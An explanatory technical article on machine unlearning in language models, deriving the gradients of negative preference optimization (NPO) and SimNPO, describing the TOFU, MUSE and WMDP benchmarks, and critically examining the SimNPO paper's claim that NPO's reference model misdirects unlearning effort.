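# Reference-model bias in negative preference optimization and the SimNPO alternative

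## How NPO unlearns, and how unlearning is scored

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen some of its training data. Developers of large language models may need to do this because people can ask for their personal data to be erased under laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, or because copyright holders object to models that reproduce their books. Developers may also want a model to lose knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Retraining from scratch without the data is the sure way to remove its influence, but it takes too much computation to repeat for every request. Researchers therefore look for updates to the existing model that need far less computation and come close to the same result.

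Negative preference optimization (NPO) is one such update. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to fix an older method that tends to wreck the model. NPO lowers the probability of the unwanted text relative to a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference model. Later that year, *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argued that this comparison makes NPO focus on the wrong examples, and proposed SimNPO, which drops the reference model and averages over the length of the response. Three of NPO's four authors also co-wrote the SimNPO paper.

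### The objective

An unlearning problem starts with two sets of examples. The forget set holds what the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples on which it should go on performing well. Each example is a prompt *x* with a response *y*, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Most methods, NPO and SimNPO among them, minimize a sum of two losses:

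$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The retain weight λ sets how much this loss counts. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss $\ell_f$.

The ideal outcome is the retrained model, one that went through the same training without the forget set. The objective does not include this model, since anyone who had it would not need to unlearn. The retrained model still gives forget responses some probability, because it can guess some of them and writes fluent sentences of the right kind. Without it as a target, a forget loss that only lowers probabilities will eventually push them below the retrained model's level and keep lowering them.

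### Why gradient ascent diverges

The simplest forget loss is the log-probability, $\ell_f=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Minimizing it means maximizing the ordinary training loss, so the method is called gradient ascent. The logarithm has no lower bound, so the loss can keep falling long after the model has stopped producing the response. Reducing the response's probability from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the loss by as much as reducing it from near certainty to one in a thousand.

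The size of the update shows the same problem, because gradient ascent pushes hardest on what the model has already forgotten. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's current probability. This derivative is 0.1 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.99 at *p* = 0.01. Zhang and colleagues make the point with a linear classifier, where the gradient for a forgotten example approaches the input vector, so every further step moves the model by about the same amount.

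They call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests, the model's general performance soon dropped to zero, its forgetting score improved briefly and then fell, and its answers turned to gibberish. Stopping early helps only if one knows when to stop, and they found no reliable pattern in when the score peaks. In their smallest task, gradient ascent reached its best score at the sixth update and then declined sharply.

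### From preference pairs to NPO

NPO comes from a method for teaching models what people like. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to one prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, with the loss

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\log r_w-\beta\log r_l)\big]$$

Here $r_w$ is the trained model's probability for the preferred response divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the probability that the reference model gives it, and $r_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected response. The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid, and β is a positive constant. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred response, or lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model.

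In unlearning, each forget example can serve as a rejected response, but nobody has supplied a preferred one. Zhang and colleagues delete the term with $r_w$ and double the factor in front. Writing $r=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the ratio that remains, and using the identity $-\log\sigma(-t)=\log(1+e^{t})$, they get

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)\big]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big]$$

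In the right-hand form, $1+r^\beta$ is always more than 1, so its logarithm is positive and the loss is bounded below by zero, which it approaches as *r* approaches zero. At the start of unlearning, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so *r* = 1 and each example contributes $(2/\beta)\log 2$ to the loss.

Differentiating $(2/\beta)\log(1+r^\beta)$ with respect to $\log\pi_\theta$ gives $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. Multiplying top and bottom by $\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta$ then yields the gradient:

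$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{2\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The last factor is the gradient-ascent step, so NPO is gradient ascent with a weight on each example. The weight starts at exactly 1 because of the factor of 2, and it shrinks towards 0 as the model's probability for the example falls below the reference model's.

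How soon the weight shrinks depends on β. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) fixed β at 0.1 for their tests of NPO in *MUSE*. At that value, the weight reaches one half when $r^{0.1}=1/3$, that is, when the response has become 59,049 times less probable. Because the probabilities of tokens multiply, a 50-token answer reaches this point once each token has lost about a fifth of its probability.

As β goes to 0, $r^\beta$ goes to 1 for any *r*, so every weight goes to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. The loss grows without limit because of the constant $(2/\beta)\log 2$, but the rest of it tends to $\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Only $\log\pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters being trained, and it is the gradient-ascent loss.

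Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for logistic regression on forget examples that are nearly orthogonal to one another, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO. Language models differ greatly from logistic regression, so the theorem illustrates the mechanism but guarantees nothing about practice. The logarithmic growth also means that NPO slows the drift without ending it. The NPO loss has a lower bound of zero, but it reaches that bound only when the response has no probability left.

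Although NPO drifts more slowly than gradient ascent, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the effects of the two gradients and found that NPO removes the targeted data less strongly. NPO's weight also measures how far an example has moved from where it began, which need not match how far it still has to go. Fan and colleagues' objection to NPO starts from this possible mismatch.

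### Three benchmarks

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Since the authors do not exist, no model can have learned about them in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. A model instead learns about them through fine-tuning, a shorter second phase on chosen data, which raises a Llama-2-7B model's score for overlap with the true answers from 0.36 to 0.98. In the standard tasks, the model must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. These tasks are called Forget01, Forget05 and Forget10, after the percentage of the data to be forgotten, and cover 40, 200 and 400 questions. The retrained model takes little compute to make, because "from scratch" here means going back to the pretrained model and fine-tuning it on the remaining authors only. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025)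 calls TOFU the de facto testbed for this kind of work.

TOFU has two main scores. One of them, model utility, measures what the model can still do. It uses three measures (the probability of the right answer, how much the model's own answer overlaps with it, and a truth ratio) on each of three sets of questions, about the retained fictitious authors, real authors, and facts about the world. The score is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting numbers, so one value near zero makes the whole score low.

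Forget quality, the other score, is computed from the truth ratio alone. For each question in the forget set, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers that follow the same template, such as "Romance" in place of the author's actual genre, "Historical Fiction". The truth ratio is the average probability of the wrong answers divided by the probability of the paraphrase. Each probability is a geometric mean over the answer's tokens, so TOFU's metric already normalizes for length, as SimNPO's loss does. The ratio is low for a model that learned the fact, because the paraphrase is more probable than the wrong answers, and higher for a model that was never trained on it. The distribution of these ratios over the forget set is then compared with the retrained model's.

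NPO clearly improved on earlier methods by these scores. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Forget05, only the NPO variants exceeded a forget quality of 0.05, their threshold for meaningful forgetting. On Forget10, only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility. When they increased the retain weight λ from 0 to 5 on Forget10, utility rose throughout. Forget quality also rose up to a weight of 2, then declined. They guess that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes its content, which is about what a retrained model would produce. Because λ affects both scores, a comparison of two forget losses means little unless λ is chosen fairly for each.

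Zhang and colleagues plotted each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) warn in *Forget What Comes Next* that rankings from a single checkpoint per method are unreliable, because the rule for picking the checkpoint can change which method ranks first.

MUSE tests unlearning on long texts rather than short answers. Its News task uses BBC articles published after August 2023, and its Books task uses the Harry Potter novels. The forget data are again added by fine-tuning, using base models that had not been trained on them. Llama-2-7B is older than the articles, and ICLM-7B's pretraining data exclude the novels. A retrained model is therefore available for both tasks. The retain set is other news articles for News and pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki for Books.

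Three measures cover forgetting. VerbMem gives the model the opening of a passage and scores how closely its continuation matches the original. KnowMem scores its answers to questions about the text, and the same measure on the retain set stands for utility. PrivLeak starts from a membership test, which tries to tell from the model's token probabilities whether a given text was in its training data. The test compares forget texts with similar texts that the model never saw, and its result is an AUC, a number between 0 and 1. As MUSE orients it, 0 means that the forget texts always look more familiar than the unseen ones, 0.5 that the test cannot separate them, and 1 that they always look stranger. PrivLeak is the relative difference from the retrained model's AUC, in percent:

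$$\text{PrivLeak}=100\cdot\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

A score of zero is ideal. A large negative score means too little unlearning, and a large positive score means too much. Unlearning too much also reveals that a text was in the forget set, because the model assigns it a lower probability than any new text, which evidently results from special treatment. On News, the retrained model's AUC is 0.47, so scores can range from −100 to about +113.

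NPO's results there show why one number is not enough. With a retain loss, it scored 1.2 on VerbMem, compared with 20.8 for the retrained model. On KnowMem it scored 54.6, closer to the 63.9 from before unlearning than to the retrained model's 33.1. Its PrivLeak was 105.8, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97. NPO had stopped the model from reciting the articles and made their text conspicuously improbable, but most of the facts remained. Utility fell to 40.5, compared with 55.0 for the retrained model. Without a retain loss, NPO reduced both memory scores and utility to zero.

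*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions to test for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, as the questions are a stand-in for that knowledge. The model learned it in pretraining rather than fine-tuning, from documents that no one has listed, so there is no retrained model to compare with. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a typical set-up, in which the forget set consists of papers and documents from the hazardous fields, the retain set is Wikipedia text, and unlearning starts directly from a pretrained model. Success means accuracy near the 25% that random guessing would give. A broken model also scores 25%, so researchers also report accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

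| Benchmark | Forget set | How the model learned the material | Ideal | Measures of forgetting | Measure of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Questions on 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | Fine-tuning | Retrained model | Forget quality | Model utility |
| MUSE | BBC news; Harry Potter novels | Fine-tuning | Retrained model | VerbMem, KnowMem, PrivLeak | KnowMem on the retain set |
| WMDP | Papers and documents from hazardous fields | Pretraining | Chance accuracy (25%) | Accuracy on hazardous questions | MMLU accuracy |

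### Reading forget quality

Fan and colleagues' main result on Forget05 is a forget quality of 0.99 for SimNPO and 0.79 for NPO. Forget quality is a *p*-value, so these scores have to be converted before they can be used to judge the size of the difference between the methods.

The Forget05 test takes two lists of 200 truth ratios, one from the unlearned model and one from the retrained model. For any value *v*, one can ask what share of each list lies at or below *v*. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic *D* is the largest difference between those two shares, over all *v*. The *p*-value is the probability that two random samples of this size from one and the same distribution would show a gap of at least *D*. With *n* values in each list it is, to a close approximation,

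$$p = 2\left(e^{-2z^2}-e^{-8z^2}+e^{-18z^2}-e^{-32z^2}+\dots\right),\qquad z=D\sqrt{n/2}$$

For *n* = 200 the square root is 10. A gap of 0.065 gives *z* = 0.65, and the terms are 0.430 − 0.034 + 0.000, which doubles to 0.79. A gap of 0.044 gives *z* = 0.44, and 0.679 − 0.213 + 0.031 − 0.002 doubles to 0.99. Real gaps come in steps of one question in 200. The nearest ones are 13 questions (0.065) and 9 questions (0.045), for which an exact calculation gives 0.793 and 0.988. The difference between NPO and SimNPO comes to about four questions in 200, at the point where the curves lie furthest apart. The conversion is rough, since both published figures are averages over five runs. (Maini and colleagues' appendix has a shorter formula that keeps only the first term. It works well for small *p*-values but fails for large ones: for a gap of 0.045 it returns 1.33.)

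Forget quality is a *p*-value, so it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap and cannot be read as a distance. A gap of 0.10 gives a forget quality of 0.99 with 40 questions, 0.27 with 200 and 0.04 with 400, so the same gap would count as almost perfect on Forget01 and as a failure on Forget10. The scale is also uneven. On Forget05, scores from 0.79 to 1 cover all gaps of 13 questions or fewer, and the score drops below 0.05 only at a gap of 28 questions. A high score means the test found no difference, which does not prove that there is none. Maini and colleagues add that a model producing gibberish can pass if its probabilities for right and wrong answers happen to be distributed like the retrained model's. They use model utility to detect such cases.

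Their checks on the metric provide a baseline for these gaps. They compared models fine-tuned on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data, using only questions that neither model in a pair had seen, so neither had anything to forget. The 95% and 99% models scored 0.9900 on 40 questions, which corresponds to a gap of 0.10, more than twice SimNPO's. The 90% and 95% models scored 0.8655 on 200 questions, which corresponds to a gap of 12 questions. NPO's gap of about 13 is about one question wider. The comparison is loose because the 90% and 95% models also differ in 5% of their training data, and Fan and colleagues used the chat version of Llama-2-7B.

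## The argument that NPO spends effort on the wrong examples

Fan and colleagues argue that the reference model causes two problems in NPO. First, a forget set contains both easy and hard examples, and NPO gives too much of its "optimization power" to the easy ones. Second, every example's gradient weight is close to 1 early in unlearning, so the weights cannot slow the method down as intended, and NPO may damage the model much as gradient ascent does.

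Fan and colleagues put this more firmly in the preprint than in the conference version. In the abstract of the preprint, which they posted in October 2024 and last revised in October 2025, they write that reference-model bias "can compromise NPO's effectiveness" and "leads to" both problems. In the abstract for NeurIPS 2025, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, they write that the bias "could cause" both problems, and they describe the harm as a "misleading impression" of how well the model has unlearned each example. This narrower claim is about NPO's measure of progress, and the algebra supports it better than it supports the claim about effort.

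In the SimNPO paper's account, each forget example has to reach a boundary, and the farther away it starts, the harder it is to unlearn. The retrained model is the natural choice for defining this boundary. Because NPO's loss depends only on the distance from the reference model, NPO can push an easy example well past the boundary while a hard one still falls short.

The mathematical part of the argument concerns examples that the original model has memorized strongly. The model gives such an example a high probability, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. NPO's weight on the example has $\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta$ in its denominator, so the weight shrinks as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ grows. Fan and colleagues conclude that NPO puts less effort into strongly memorized examples, although these need more.

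### Does a high reference probability mean a low weight?

NPO's weight on an example is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so for a given β it depends only on $r$. That ratio starts at 1 for every example, whether the model gives the example a probability of 0.9 or one in a billion. A high $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ lowers the weight only if $\pi_\theta$ stays fixed while $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ goes up, and at the start the two are equal. The criticism that NPO's weights are flat at the start relies on this equality. If all the weights start near 1 regardless of difficulty, NPO cannot be giving hard examples lower weights at that stage.

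Two invented answers illustrate when the inference does hold. Both have 50 tokens, and β is 0.1. The original model gives answer A's tokens an average probability of 0.99 and answer B's an average of 0.50, so A is the strongly memorized one. Suppose the retrained model would give the tokens of both answers an average probability of 0.40.

| Stage | A: average token probability | A: weight | B: average token probability | B: weight |
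|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Each token has lost a fifth of its probability | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Both answers at the retrained model's level | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

The last row matches Fan and colleagues' argument. The two answers now have the same probability, and A's weight is about one twenty-third of B's. But A's weight is low because its probability has already fallen from 0.99 to 0.40, where it should stop. The problem in that row is B, which NPO keeps pushing down at half strength.

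The middle row is better evidence against NPO. Both answers have fallen by the same proportion, so they have the same weight. But B has reached its target, while A has covered only a quarter of the distance to its own, measured in log-probability. NPO's weight shrinks on the same schedule for all examples of a given length, regardless of where they started or how far they still have to fall. On this reading, the charge of uneven effort holds for the later part of unlearning but cannot apply to the beginning. It also fits poorly with Fan and colleagues' statement elsewhere in the paper that NPO's weights do begin to reflect difficulty in the later stages.

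NPO would do better with the retrained model as the reference. The ratio *r* would be above 1 while the model being unlearned still gave an example a higher probability than the retrained model does, and the weight would then lie between 1 and 2. The weight would reach 1 when the two probabilities matched and shrink if the example's probability fell further. Even with this ideal reference, NPO would not stop in the right place, because a weight of 1 at the matching point still gives a full gradient-ascent step.

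Even if the original model is a poor guide to when an example has been unlearned enough, it may still be useful as an anchor that keeps the new model from changing too much. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO, which has no term to limit departure from the original model, often drifted far from it and lost much of their utility, even with a retain loss. NPO's anchor is loose, because it compares the two models only on the forget set.

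### What length does to the weight

Fan and colleagues also use length as a sign of difficulty. They expect long responses to be easier to unlearn and NPO to waste effort on them. For support they cite *SimPO* (2024), which introduced the reference-free preference training that SimNPO adapts. It reports that models tend to produce lower-quality text when they generate longer sequences. This finding concerns text a model writes itself, but GPT-4 wrote TOFU's answers, so their length is weak evidence of how well the model being unlearned knows them.

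Length does affect NPO's weight, but for a different reason. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so log *r* is also a sum. Suppose each of *n* tokens loses δ nats of log-probability (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Then log *r* = −*n*δ, and the weight is

$$w=\frac{2}{1+e^{\beta n\delta}}$$

With δ = 0.1, each token becomes about 10% less probable. At β = 0.1, the weights are as follows.

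| Tokens in the response | Total fall in log-probability (nats) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.24 |
| 2,048 | 204.8 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

The tokens have changed by the same amount in all four cases, but NPO is still nine tenths as strong as gradient ascent at 20 tokens and has practically stopped at 2,048.

Any fixed reference would have this effect, including the retrained model. Once a response's log-probability had fallen to its value under the retrained model, a further drop of 0.1 nats per token would give the same four weights. The effect occurs because the log-ratio is summed over tokens, so dividing it by the number of tokens would remove the effect while keeping the reference model.

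The weights of long responses are also the first to shrink, which goes against Fan and colleagues' argument that NPO puts too much effort into long responses.

### Effort is weight times gradient

The weight multiplies the gradient-ascent step, and that step has a size of its own. A fuller definition of the effort that NPO puts into an example is the product of the two:

$$\text{effort}=w\cdot\big\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big\rVert$$

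Fan and colleagues argue from the weight alone, but the second factor, the gradient of the response's log-probability, partly supports their expectation about length. This gradient is a sum over tokens, so a 200-token response contributes ten times as many token gradients as a 20-token one. If those gradients point in similar directions, the long response gets ten times the effort at the start, when both weights are 1. After a fall of 0.1 nats per token, the weights reduce that ratio to about 2.6. Long responses can thus get more effort early and less later, and the early surplus does not come from the reference model.

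For memorization, the size of the gradient matters even more. If a token has probability *p*, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own raw score is 1 − *p*, which is why gradient ascent pushes hardest on forgotten text. The derivatives with respect to the other tokens' scores are equal in size to those tokens' probabilities, which also add up to 1 − *p*. The length of the whole gradient is therefore between 1 − *p* and √2(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.99 it is at most 0.014, and at *p* = 0.5 it is at least 0.5. The gradient in the network's parameters also depends on how strongly the scores respond to them, but it is generally small when the gradient in the scores is small.

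If the tokens within each answer are all equally probable, each token of answer A gets about a fiftieth of the effort that each token of answer B gets at the start of unlearning. (In practice, a few surprising tokens often account for most of a response's gradient.) Gradient ascent has the same imbalance, as does any loss that lowers log-probability without giving memorized examples enough extra weight to compensate. Fan and colleagues are right that strongly memorized examples can get too little effort, but early in unlearning this happens because of how a model turns scores into probabilities.

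A calculation for a single token shows how much this slows things down. Let *z* be the log of the odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and let gradient ascent change only the token's own score. Then *z* falls at a rate of 1 − *p*, which equals $1/(1+e^{z})$, and the time needed to bring it from $z_0$ down to $z_1$ is

$$t=(z_0-z_1)+(e^{z_0}-e^{z_1})$$

A token's probability *p* takes 105 units of time to fall from 0.99 to 0.15, and 92 of those are spent between 0.99 and 0.90. A token that starts at 0.50 reaches 0.15 in 2.6 units, about 41 times as fast. The slow start also occurs in a real model, but the ratio could be very different because tokens share parameters, so lowering one token's probability also changes the probabilities of others.

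At first, NPO's weight reduces this imbalance. Suppose B's probability per token has dropped to 0.25, while A's has only gone from 0.99 to 0.98. Under gradient ascent, B would get about 38 times as much effort per token as A. Under NPO, B's weight has shrunk to 0.06 while A's is still 0.97, so B gets only a little over twice as much. The reference model causes this correction, because B falls faster and so moves away from its starting point first.

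The correction is temporary. Once the model starts to forget A, A's gradient grows quickly, and the effort on each of its tokens rises from about 0.01 at the start to about 0.10 when the average token probability is 0.79. The shrinking weight then reduces the effort to about 0.01 by the time the average probability reaches 0.40. If the retrained model's average probability for A were below 0.40, NPO would be applying little effort while A's probability still needed to fall.

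A loss could instead give extra weight to tokens that the model still predicts confidently. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) compared weighting schemes and found that these worked better overall than schemes that favour low-likelihood tokens.

### How long the weights stay flat

The criticism that NPO weights all examples equally is exactly true at the first step, but how long it stays true depends on the length of the response. At β = 0.1, the weight stays above 0.9 until the response's log-probability has fallen by 2 nats in total. That is 0.1 nats per token for a 20-token answer but only 0.001 for a 2,048-token passage, so the weights of long texts drop below 0.9 almost at once. Fan and colleagues recorded the weights during the first epoch (one pass through the forget set) and found that most were near 1 but the spread was large.

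For a 50-token answer, a drop of 2 nats lowers the per-token probability from 0.99 to about 0.95. In Fan and colleagues' runs on Forget05, the average token probability on the forget set was 0.99 before unlearning and 0.15 in the retrained model, a gap of 1.9 nats per token. The flat stretch therefore covers only about 2% of the gap, but it may still take up much of the training. If every token followed the single-token calculation, getting down to 0.95 would take about three quarters of the time gradient ascent needs to reach 0.15.

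It is less clear whether a long period of near-gradient ascent does harm. The gradients of memorized answers are small during this period, which should protect the model. The widely used Adam family of optimizers weakens that protection because these optimizers divide each step by the recent size of the gradients. Multiplying all the gradients by the same weight then has little effect on the step size, whether the weight is 0.5 or 1. Differences in weight between examples still matter, as does the balance between the forget and retain losses.

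### Which examples are hard?

Fan and colleagues move between three notions of difficulty. They treat short responses as harder than long ones, and strongly memorized responses as harder than weakly memorized ones. Their boundary implies a third notion, the distance between the original model and the retrained model. This third notion is the one that matters for unlearning, so the other two are useful only as far as they predict it.

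Three invented answers, similar to those in TOFU, show how NPO's effort on an answer can be out of proportion to the answer's distance from the retrained model. Distance here is how far the answer's log-probability per token would have to fall to reach the retrained model's level.

| Answer | Tokens | Original model | Retrained model | By length | By memorization | By distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
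| An author born in Paris writes in French | 10 | 0.99 | 0.80 | Hard | Hard | Easy (0.21 nats) |
| A list of an author's invented book titles | 80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Easy | Easier | Hard (2.20 nats) |
| An author's date of birth | 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Hard | Easy | Medium (1.10 nats) |

The model has memorized the answer about French very well, but there is little to unlearn because a model that never saw it would guess it anyway. The book titles are impossible to guess. At β = 0.1, NPO's weight on an answer drops to one half once the answer's total log-probability has fallen by 11 nats. That is five times as far as the French answer should fall, but only 6% of how far the list of titles should fall. NPO would therefore over-forget the short answer and under-forget the long one. Fan and colleagues predict the opposite effect of length.

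An example's distance from the retrained model also doesn't determine how many steps it needs. An answer at 0.999 per token must fall 1.90 nats to reach 0.15, barely more than the 1.89 nats for an answer at 0.99. But its initial gradient is a tenth of the size, and by the single-token calculation it needs nearly ten times as many steps. Memorization can therefore make an example slow to unlearn without putting it much further from the retrained model.

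On TOFU, this is probably the main way memorization matters. The average token probability before unlearning is 0.99, so few answers can be weakly memorized. Even allowing for rounding, at most 6 of the 200 answers in Forget05 can start below 0.5, and at most 30 below 0.9. Fan and colleagues created a separate contrast between strong and weak memorization for one experiment. In the standard task, nearly all the answers start at about the same probability, and how far each must fall depends mostly on how well the retrained model can guess it.

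The reference model then has little influence on the weights. For a 50-token answer with a probability of 0.99 per token, $\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta$ is 0.95. Replacing it with 1 would change the initial weight from 1 to 0.97, and the weight at a probability of 0.79 per token from 0.49 to 0.48. If NPO misdirects its effort on the standard TOFU task, it must be mostly because of the length of the answers and the size of their gradients.

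## SimNPO's loss and what it changes

SimNPO adapts SimPO, a method for training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. DPO, the method behind NPO, gives each response a score, called its reward, that compares the trained model with the reference model. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token instead:

$$r_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\qquad\qquad r_{\text{SimPO}}=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

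Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in the response. *SimPO* gives two reasons for the change. First, a model generates text from its own probabilities, without a reference model, so a good ratio does not guarantee that the model will produce the preferred response. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Second, a sum of log-probabilities is usually lower for a longer response, so training on the sum would inflate the probabilities of long responses. SimPO also has a margin γ, the amount by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the rejected one's.

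Fan and colleagues put SimPO's reward into NPO's loss and keep the margin:

$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

SimPO has no reference model, but it still compares two responses with each other. SimNPO has only the forget response, so it can compare that response only with a constant.

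Fan and colleagues add the usual retain loss with weight λ, but other researchers sometimes omit it. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as having no explicit retain objective. A low utility score for that version is weak evidence about the version in the SimNPO paper.

### The gradient

The loss is easier to read in terms of the average token probability, $q=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$. Since $-\log\sigma(-t)=\log(1+e^t)$, each example contributes

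$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\gamma}q^{\beta}\right)$$

As with NPO, this is always positive and approaches zero only as the response's probability does. Its derivative with respect to log *q* is $2e^{\gamma}q^{\beta}/(1+e^{\gamma}q^{\beta})$. Because log *q* is the response's log-probability divided by |*y*|, the chain rule adds a factor of 1/|*y*|. With γ = 0, Fan and colleagues' default, the gradient is

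$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{SimNPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta/|y|}}{1+\pi_\theta^{\beta/|y|}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The gradient weight therefore has two parts. The smoothing factor, *s* = $2q^\beta/(1+q^\beta)$, shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the model forgets, while 1/|*y*| stays constant.

### A constant in place of the reference model

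SimNPO is a special case of NPO, apart from a scale factor. Suppose NPO has the temperature β/|*y*| instead of β, and a reference that gives every token the same probability *c*, so that $\pi_{\text{ref}}=c^{|y|}$. Its loss for one example is then

$$\frac{2|y|}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{q}{c}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

If $c=e^{-\gamma/\beta}$, then $(q/c)^\beta=e^\gamma q^\beta$, and the expression is |*y*| times SimNPO's loss. SimNPO is therefore NPO with a temperature of β/|*y*|, a loss scaled by 1/|*y*|, and a constant reference that assigns every token a probability of $e^{-\gamma/\beta}$.

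At γ = 0 this constant is 1, as though the reference model gave every response a probability of 1. No real model could do this, since its probabilities for all the possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, but the loss can still be computed. SimNPO measures how far a response lies below a level that is the same for all responses, rather than how far it has fallen from its own starting point, as NPO does.

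A more obvious way to remove the reference model is to set $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to zero in NPO's gradient. The weight then becomes $2\pi_\theta^\beta/\pi_\theta^\beta=2$ for every example at every step. (Fan and colleagues give it as 1, which doesn't affect the argument.) The result is gradient ascent up to a constant, because NPO's weight shrinks only as a response's probability falls below its probability under the reference model, and no probability can fall below zero.

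A constant reference of 1 avoids this problem but creates another on long texts unless the loss also averages over tokens (length normalization). For a 2,048-token passage with an average token probability of 0.5, the smoothing factor without averaging would be about 4 × 10⁻⁶² at β = 0.1 before unlearning began, so the method would never unlearn the passage. With averaging and β = 2.5, the smoothing factor is 0.30.

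### Weights at the start of unlearning

With β = 2.5, an answer whose average token probability is 0.98 has $q^\beta=0.951$ and a starting weight of 0.97/|*y*|. An answer at 0.30 has $q^\beta=0.049$ and a starting weight of 0.09/|*y*|. NPO gives both a starting weight of 1. At the first step, then, only SimNPO gives a strongly memorized answer more weight than a weakly memorized one of the same length.

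SimNPO's weighting partly corrects the imbalance in effort caused by gradient size. If all the tokens within an answer are equally probable, the gradient per token is roughly 35 times as large at a token probability of 0.30 as at 0.98. NPO starts with that ratio. For two answers of equal length, SimNPO reduces it to about 3.4, so the weakly memorized answer still gets more effort.

On standard TOFU, however, the model starts out having strongly memorized nearly all the answers, so SimNPO's smoothing factor barely varies between them. At β = 2.5, the factor is 0.94 for an answer with a geometric-mean token probability of 0.95 and 1.00 for one at 0.999, so two such answers of equal length differ in weight by less than 7%. Length matters much more, since a 10-token answer gets eight times the weight of an 80-token answer with the same mean token probability. SimNPO's starting weights on TOFU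 are therefore close to 1/|*y*| and carry almost no other information about difficulty.

Fan and colleagues plotted the weights against answer length on Forget05 and found that SimNPO gave more weight to short answers in the first two epochs and more uniform weights later. They interpret the early pattern as SimNPO prioritizing examples that are harder to forget, but the formula would produce it even if length had nothing to do with difficulty. The later uniformity doesn't show that SimNPO has stopped favoring short answers. Two answers with the same average token probability keep the same ratio of weights throughout, and the gap between their weights narrows because both shrink.

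The word "priority" also needs care, because multiplying by 1/|*y*| turns the sum of a response's token gradients into an average. Each example therefore counts about equally at the start under SimNPO, while each token counts equally under NPO, so long answers have more total influence there.

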